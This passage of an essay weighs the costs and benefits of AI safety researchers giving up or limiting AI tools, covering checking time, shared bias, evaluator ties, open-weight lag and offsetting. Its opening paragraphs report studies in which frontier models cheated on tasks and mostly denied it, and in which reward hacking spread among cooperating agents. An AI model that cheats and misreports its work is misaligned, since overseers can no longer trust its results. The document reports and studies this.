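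Asking a model whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it.

Even catching a cheat may not stop it from spreading when several agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents that could see one another's submissions. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, they cheated 94% of the time. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. The habit also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A researcher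 who runs a team of agents should therefore delete rejected cheats from the shared record, not just mark them wrong.

All this checking takes time. The safety researcher in the earlier example did 40 hours' worth of work in 30 hours with AI. Five extra hours of checking would reduce U from 1.33 to 1.14, and ten would cancel the gain. A researcher who can't check a result in the time AI saves would do better to produce it by hand. That is a reason to refuse AI for some tasks, but not for writing a script that the researcher can test in five minutes.

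Outside review can't replace the researcher's own checking. Kirgis and colleagues point out that when NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

### Thinking alike

Researchers who check everything an AI tells them may still end up working on the same things as each other. A 2026 LessWrong post argues that reliance on AI could make the safety field neglect its central problems. Many safety researchers now use Claude or ChatGPT for everything from theoretical advice to life coaching. The writer compared this to the leaders of the US, the UK, China and the EU all taking advice from the same few consultants.

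The argument is that researchers do more of whatever AI does well, since it has become easy, and less of what it does badly or refuses to do. Anyone who resists looks slow and inefficient, and may actually become so. If the models also have a hidden bias towards certain methods or theories, their users gradually accept it without question. For example, Claude might favour one theory of how neural networks represent ideas, and people who talk to it every day might adopt that theory without ever comparing it with the alternatives. Researchers have always followed fashions, but AI would push many of them in the same direction at once, because almost everyone uses the same few models.

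A researcher on the Effective Altruism Forum described something similar happening at a planning day for an AI safety grant proposal. The lead author opened with ten ideas from ChatGPT and cancelled the brainstorming. People who suggested their own ideas were told that the list was settled. The researcher thought the ideas were dull and six years out of date, but the project got its funding. This is one person's account, and a group of academics can also write a dull proposal without AI.

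Few studies have measured whether using AI narrows research. Hao and colleagues found that papers using AI covered slightly narrower ground, but their finding mostly concerns older kinds of AI. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* offers a small hint about newer models, from a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 couldn't improve on the existing record, so they started from the previous record-holder's method. Every run of both models settled on the same minor change, a slightly shorter training schedule, so using both companies' models would have added little variety. The newer Fable did find new ideas, so the sameness may shrink as models improve.

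Nobody seems to have measured whether safety researchers' ideas have become more alike. It wouldn't be hard to test. Researchers could randomly assign groups to propose experiments with or without AI, then have judges who didn't know which groups had used it count the distinct ideas. Other groups could write down their own ideas before consulting AI.

If people in those groups came up with as many ideas as people without AI, researchers could keep most of their independence by changing the order of their work. Full abstention would still protect them from influences that build up over months of conversation, which a one-day experiment would miss, but it wouldn't protect them from ideas their colleagues got from Claude.

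### Depending on the companies

Evaluators often depend on the companies whose models they test. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and discloses that they have given it model access and tokens (the units in which companies measure and charge for model use). Its staff use these for their own research and engineering as well as for testing models. Free tokens for an evaluator's everyday engineering are closer to a gift than free tokens for testing a model, which are hard to object to because the test is about that company's product.

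An evaluator's staff may soften a criticism of an AI company because they expect to need early access to its next model, even if the company never threatens them. But METR's estimate of how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's research was higher than Anthropic itself had publicly stated three months earlier, which one would not expect from a timid evaluator. This single example can't show what METR might have published with no ties at all.

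Giving up the tools wouldn't remove a researcher's other ties to AI companies. Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, took no money from AI companies in 2025, but its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from donations by OpenAI employees. Transluce refuses funding that gives a donor control over its results, and promises to disclose any free computing power it accepts. A standard from the AI Evaluator Forum requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy of this kind.

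Such ties can damage an assessor's reputation even if they never affect its findings. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that members of a supposedly independent UN panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which the panel had assessed. A journalist could write a similar story about assessors who accept free tokens.

Disclosure lets readers allow for a possible bias but doesn't remove it. Paying for everyday tools removes one source of bias and is cheap. Plans at $200 a month for ten staff cost $24,000 a year, far less than a single salary. Large experiments cost more, and no evaluator can buy access to a model that a company hasn't released. Evaluators can get that access only through the company's goodwill or a law requiring the company to grant it. An evaluator that abstained from using AI models would be fully independent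 of the companies but unable to evaluate their models.

Advocates for new laws have an easier choice than researchers because they rarely need early access to AI tools. They can pay for their own subscriptions or do without, so they have little reason to accept a company's free credits.

### The value of a few people who don't use AI

A small group of non-users could protect the field against errors that all its AI users share. Suppose a safety problem has ten possible approaches, only one of which works, and 100 researchers are choosing between them. If they all follow the same AI suggestion, and it is no better than a guess, there is a 90% chance that nobody tries the right approach. If ten of them instead choose independently at random, the chance falls to about 31%, and with 20 it falls to about 11%.

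The first ten independent researchers therefore provide most of the benefit. They also help when AI gives better advice. If its suggestion is right half the time, ten of them reduce the chance of missing the right approach from 50% to about 17%. In practice, the benefit would be smaller because they would read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues as everyone else, so their choices wouldn't be fully independent.

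If 10% of the field abstains and U is 1.33, the field loses a modest 2.5% or so of its possible output, or less if the non-users are mostly theorists. But the field might lose less if other researchers abstained instead of those who refuse AI out of fear of catastrophe.

Non-users could also help if researchers discovered that a widely used model had been falsifying results in safety experiments. Somebody would have to redo the important experiments without it, and people who had kept up their skills could start at once. Studies of how much AI helps also need people willing to work without it, and METR found that such people have become hard to find. Committed abstainers would be a biased sample, but they could at least show what skilled people can still do without AI.

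But researchers don't have to avoid AI all their lives to be able to check other people's work. The reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study could see what was wrong with the agents' papers because they had spent months on the same questions, and they could have seen it whether or not they used AI. A reviewer who had never used an agent might not think to ask how many training runs the agent had left out of its report.

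A minority of non-users also can't act as a check if nobody listens to it. Non-users will usually publish less, so funders who reward volume would gradually push them out. The LessWrong writer who warned about shared tools suggested paying some people to watch for drift in the field and others to do research that AI does badly. A funder could start by reserving a few grants for such work and judging the recipients by whether they find mistakes or ideas that AI users missed. If they found none after several years, the case for keeping a minority of non-users would be much weaker.

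## How much of the cost can partial refusal avoid?

Partial refusal can probably avoid most of the loss in output for someone who objects only to paying the leading AI companies. By a rough calculation, a researcher who switches to the best open-weight model keeps about 90% of the output they would have with the best AI on sale, while one who gives up AI entirely keeps half. But each kind of partial refusal satisfies only some of the reasons for abstaining, and many people in the safety field object to open-weight models too.

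| Option | Reason it satisfies | Output lost compared with unrestricted use | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models a year old | Not wanting to add demand for new ones | About 35% | The same company still gets the money |
| Open-weight models | Not wanting to pay frontier companies | 10–20%, perhaps more | Nobody can recall released weights |
| One company's products | Disapproval of another company's conduct | Almost none | The favoured company is racing too |
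| Free accounts | Not wanting to pay | Little for light users, a lot for heavy ones | Advertisements and data still help the company |
| Limits by task | Wanting to keep skills or avoid trivial use | About 8% if AI does only the coding | The subscription costs the same |
| Offsetting | Wanting to make up for the harm | None, but the price doubles | Paying may be wrong in itself |
| Some members abstain | Individual conscience, public example | 1–13%, depending on who abstains | The organisation still pays |

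### What a three-month lag costs

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which people can use only through a company's service. For each open model, Raschka looked up when a closed model first reached the same score on an index designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

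The survey of technical workers by METR (2026) gives a way to convert these lags into uplift. The median respondent put U at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026. If it grew by the same percentage every month, a person whose tools are L months behind has:

U = 2 × (1.3/2)^(L/12)

| Tools | Lag | U | Output compared with the newest tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest closed model | None | 2.0 | 100% |
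| Best open-weight model | 3 months | 1.8 | 90% |
| Best American open-weight model | 6 months | 1.6 | 81% |
| Model from a year ago | 12 months | 1.3 | 65% |
| No AI | – | 1.0 | 50% |

The respondents expected slower growth after that, to 2.5 by March 2027. If they were right, a three-month lag now reduces a person's output by only about 5%, and a six-month lag by about 11%.

However, all these values of U are self-reported. If people overestimated them by a factor of 1.5, as the programmers in METR's first trial did, the true values are about 1.3 with the newest tools, 1.2 with Kimi and 1.07 with Ergo. A researcher who insisted on an American open-weight model would then be barely better off than one who refused all AI.

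The lag may also be longer than three months. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because developers of open models trained on the public questions or tuned their models to them. The gap on real work is probably wider still, though this is speculation. With a ten-month lag, U is 1.4 and the researcher keeps 70% of their possible output. However, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose bugs can lower the scores and make the gap on private tests look too wide.

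Kimi's rank depends heavily on who measures it. When it came out in October, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it above every closed model except Claude Opus 5.5. But 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that it came only 13th in Agent Arena, which estimates how well models do in real users' sessions from signs such as praise, complaints and failed commands.

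How much partial refusal helps also depends on the task. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, reports that Kimi scored 65.7% on a test of command-line work, almost level with Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. On a test of rebuilding whole programs, Kimi scored 31.5%, compared with 65.0% for a closed rival. A researcher who wants help with short scripts may hardly notice the difference, but one who wants an agent to build a large experiment from scratch probably will.

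METR's pilot with the script for training a model is the only experimental check, and it suggests that using an older model can slow people down a lot. People using Fable 5 were 1.8 times as fast as those using Opus 4.6, which came out about four months earlier. The formula predicts a factor of only about 1.15 for a lag of that length. The task was unusually well suited to AI, so the average loss should be smaller than the pilot found, but it could easily be larger than the formula implies. The newsletter Interconnects, which follows open models closely, also argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, and its writer still pays for those models.

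Moonshot's models were among those that cheated most in Gray Swan's tests, so their output may need more checking. If a researcher with U = 1.8 has to spend five more hours of a 40-hour week on checking, U falls to about 1.6, the same loss as from another three months' lag.

The lag between open and closed models may also change. In 2023, Llama 2, then a leading open model, scored about half as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo on a combined measure by the research firm SemiAnalysis. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest in January 2025 and had grown since. Someone who adopts open-weight models on principle has to be willing to keep using them if they fall further behind.

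### Running a model without paying its maker

Kimi K3.1 Pro is free to download but costs money to run. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and 问舟 puts the files at about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed. Just holding them in memory would take 18 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes each. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, 160 working hours cost $5,760 a month. For one researcher, that is nearly 30 times the price of a $200 subscription. If 30 colleagues share the chips, it comes to $192 each, provided the chips can handle that much use. The money goes to a cloud company and, indirectly, to the makers of AI chips, who also profit from the race to build stronger models.

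Moonshot's own service is much cheaper. Willison lists its price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Opus 5.5. But paying Moonshot funds a company that is trying to catch up with the frontier, so it doesn't satisfy someone who objects to funding frontier AI in general. Paying an independent host avoids funding Moonshot, though performance may be slightly worse.

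Some people may not need such a large model. A programmer commenting on *How far behind are open models?* had access to Opus 4.6 but sometimes chose an open model with 27 billion parameters, about a hundredth of Kimi's size. The smaller model did a lot of boring work well, and its limits forced the programmer to supervise it closely and keep understanding the code, which can be an advantage for someone worried about losing their skills.

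### Released weights can't be recalled

If a company finds that people are using its closed model to plan attacks, it can add filters or withdraw the model. Once thousands of people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can get the copies back, and anyone with some skill can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. This is the safety field's main objection to open-weight models.

The danger already exists in computer security. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 researchers found that an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Moonshot tried to reduce this kind of risk by removing cybersecurity material from Kimi's training before releasing the weights. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, Kimi's score fell only from 90.5% to 81.0%.

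Downloading Kimi can make further releases more likely, even though the current one has already happened, because downloads can help a developer attract investors and staff, much as free accounts help OpenAI. A strong open model three months behind the closed ones also puts pressure on closed companies to keep advancing their models. And a short lag leaves little time to prepare defences after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model and before anybody can download a model that has it.

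The objection is weaker for old open-weight models. Any harm their release enabled is already possible, and their developers gain little from another download. Safety researchers also have a good reason to use open models, because they can examine and alter the models' inner workings. Someone who dislikes both closed companies and new open releases could reasonably compromise by using open models that are at least a year old and accepting the larger loss of output.

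### Do older models reduce demand?

Jacob1 hoped that sticking to old versions of ChatGPT would avoid adding demand for new ones. Doing so probably reduces demand very little if the user keeps paying. A $20 subscription brings in $20 whichever version the subscriber uses, and the company can spend all of it on developing the next one. Dickens's model calculates harm from revenue, so it gives the same harm for old and new versions.

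Partial refusal can reduce how much money Anthropic gets from people who pay by the token. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives the price of Anthropic's newest top model as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The slightly older Opus 5.5 costs half as much. Mowshowitz thinks Fable 5.2 won't be noticeably better for most purposes but is well worth having for difficult, complex or long tasks. A researcher who sent a fifth of their tokens to Fable 5.2 and the rest to Opus 5.5 would pay Anthropic 40% less than if they used only Fable 5.2, and might lose almost nothing in the quality of their results.

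Using old models might also work as a signal to the company that makes them. If millions of customers ignored a new model, the company would have less reason to spend billions on another. But it couldn't tell principled customers from those who were saving money or preferred the old model's style, and it might respond by cutting the new model's price. It could also withdraw the old model, which would end the boycott. And a person who always stays a year behind still buys every generation eventually. Giving up about a third of one's output is a large sacrifice for such an uncertain effect.

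### One company's products, or a free account

Felix, the student newspaper of Imperial College London, polled its Instagram followers after OpenAI's Pentagon deal. Of those who had switched from ChatGPT, two thirds chose Claude and 19% chose Gemini. Switching is a small sacrifice, but a company that behaves well in one dispute may not do so in the next. A MediaPost columnist who moved to Claude over the deal noted that Anthropic's chief executive was reportedly already negotiating with the Pentagon again.

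Some people pay a favoured company in the hope that it will spend part of the money on alignment research. Dickens made this argument in a first draft but dropped it after finding no strong reason to think that extra revenue increases total spending on alignment.

Using a free account withholds subscription revenue, but it became a less complete form of refusal in 2026, when OpenAI began showing advertisements. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies could pull ahead of open ones by training directly on user feedback, which free users can also supply. Vincent's *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* (2026) encourages people to control how companies use their data and to make it easy to switch products. A free user who blocks advertisements and opts out of training gives the company much less.

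A policy analyst who asks a few questions a day could manage with a free account, but a researcher who runs coding agents all day would soon reach its limits. Nobody seems to have measured how much of U a free account provides.

### Limits by task

In the earlier example of a safety researcher's week, using AI for both coding and writing cut 40 hours of work to 30. With AI for coding only, the work takes 32.8 hours (4.8 of coding, 12 of writing and 16 of thinking and meetings), so U falls from 1.33 to 1.22. The researcher produces about 8% less than with AI for both, and keeps nearly three quarters of the time saved. They still do the thinking that writing involves, and readers have no AI-written text to distrust. Using AI for writing only would be a much worse choice, with a U of about 1.08.

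Limiting the tasks they use AI for does little for people who object to funding AI companies, unless they also switch to a cheaper plan. Someone who pays $20 a month and stops using AI for entertainment still pays $20, and the company saves the cost of answering them. Limits are more useful for protecting skills and judgement. A rule such as "no AI for first drafts" is easier to keep than "only when it really matters", because people can almost always persuade themselves that today's task matters.

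### Offsetting as a policy

Dickens had already given a lot of money to AI safety, but none of it specifically to offset a subscription. After working out the $0.87 estimate, Dickens decided to donate an extra $240 a year, a dollar for every dollar spent on Claude. Dickens rounded up from 87 cents because the estimate was too imprecise to justify the exact figure.

This policy is easy to remember, and people who run expensive agents give more because the donation grows with the bill. It also doubles the price of every use, which discourages people from paying for AI that barely helps them. A donor who can find safety projects twice as effective as the average would do twice as much good per dollar as Dickens's model assumes.

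The donation has to be extra, though. A person who already planned to give $5,000 to safety charities and now calls $240 of it an offset isn't giving any more. This is harder for organisations. A safety non-profit with ten $200-a-month plans would owe $24,000 a year under Dickens's rule. If it takes that from a grant for safety work and gives it to another safety group, the field has no more money than before. The money has to come from outside the field's existing budget, for instance from staff who give up some of their own spending.

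### Letting some members abstain

An organisation can set different rules for different people. One forum user, who once worked on climate change and tried to give up fossil fuels completely, thought the most effective climate campaigners do use them, for instance to fly to meetings. The user still saw value in people who abstain entirely, because they "all play different roles", but admitted this view might be a rationalisation.

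The loss in output depends mostly on who abstains. Suppose an organisation has ten engineers with U = 2 and ten campaigners with U = 1.1. If everyone uses AI, they produce as much as 31 people without it. The organisation loses about 1% of that output if four campaigners abstain, and about 13% if four engineers do. The public is also most likely to see the campaigners' example, so an organisation that calls for a boycott could get most of the credibility of full abstention with only a small part of the lost output.

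That credibility may not last if a journalist asks which AI tools the organisation pays for. A spokesperson who refuses ChatGPT while 16 colleagues use it could look more hypocritical than one who openly uses it for work, especially if the organisation chose its abstainers for their public role. It would be safer to let staff decide for themselves whether to abstain, and to publish what the whole organisation buys and why.

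Managers would also have to avoid penalizing abstainers, for instance by not basing promotions on the number of reports people write. And abstainers would not be fully separate from AI, since they will read summaries Claude drafted and rely on code it wrote.
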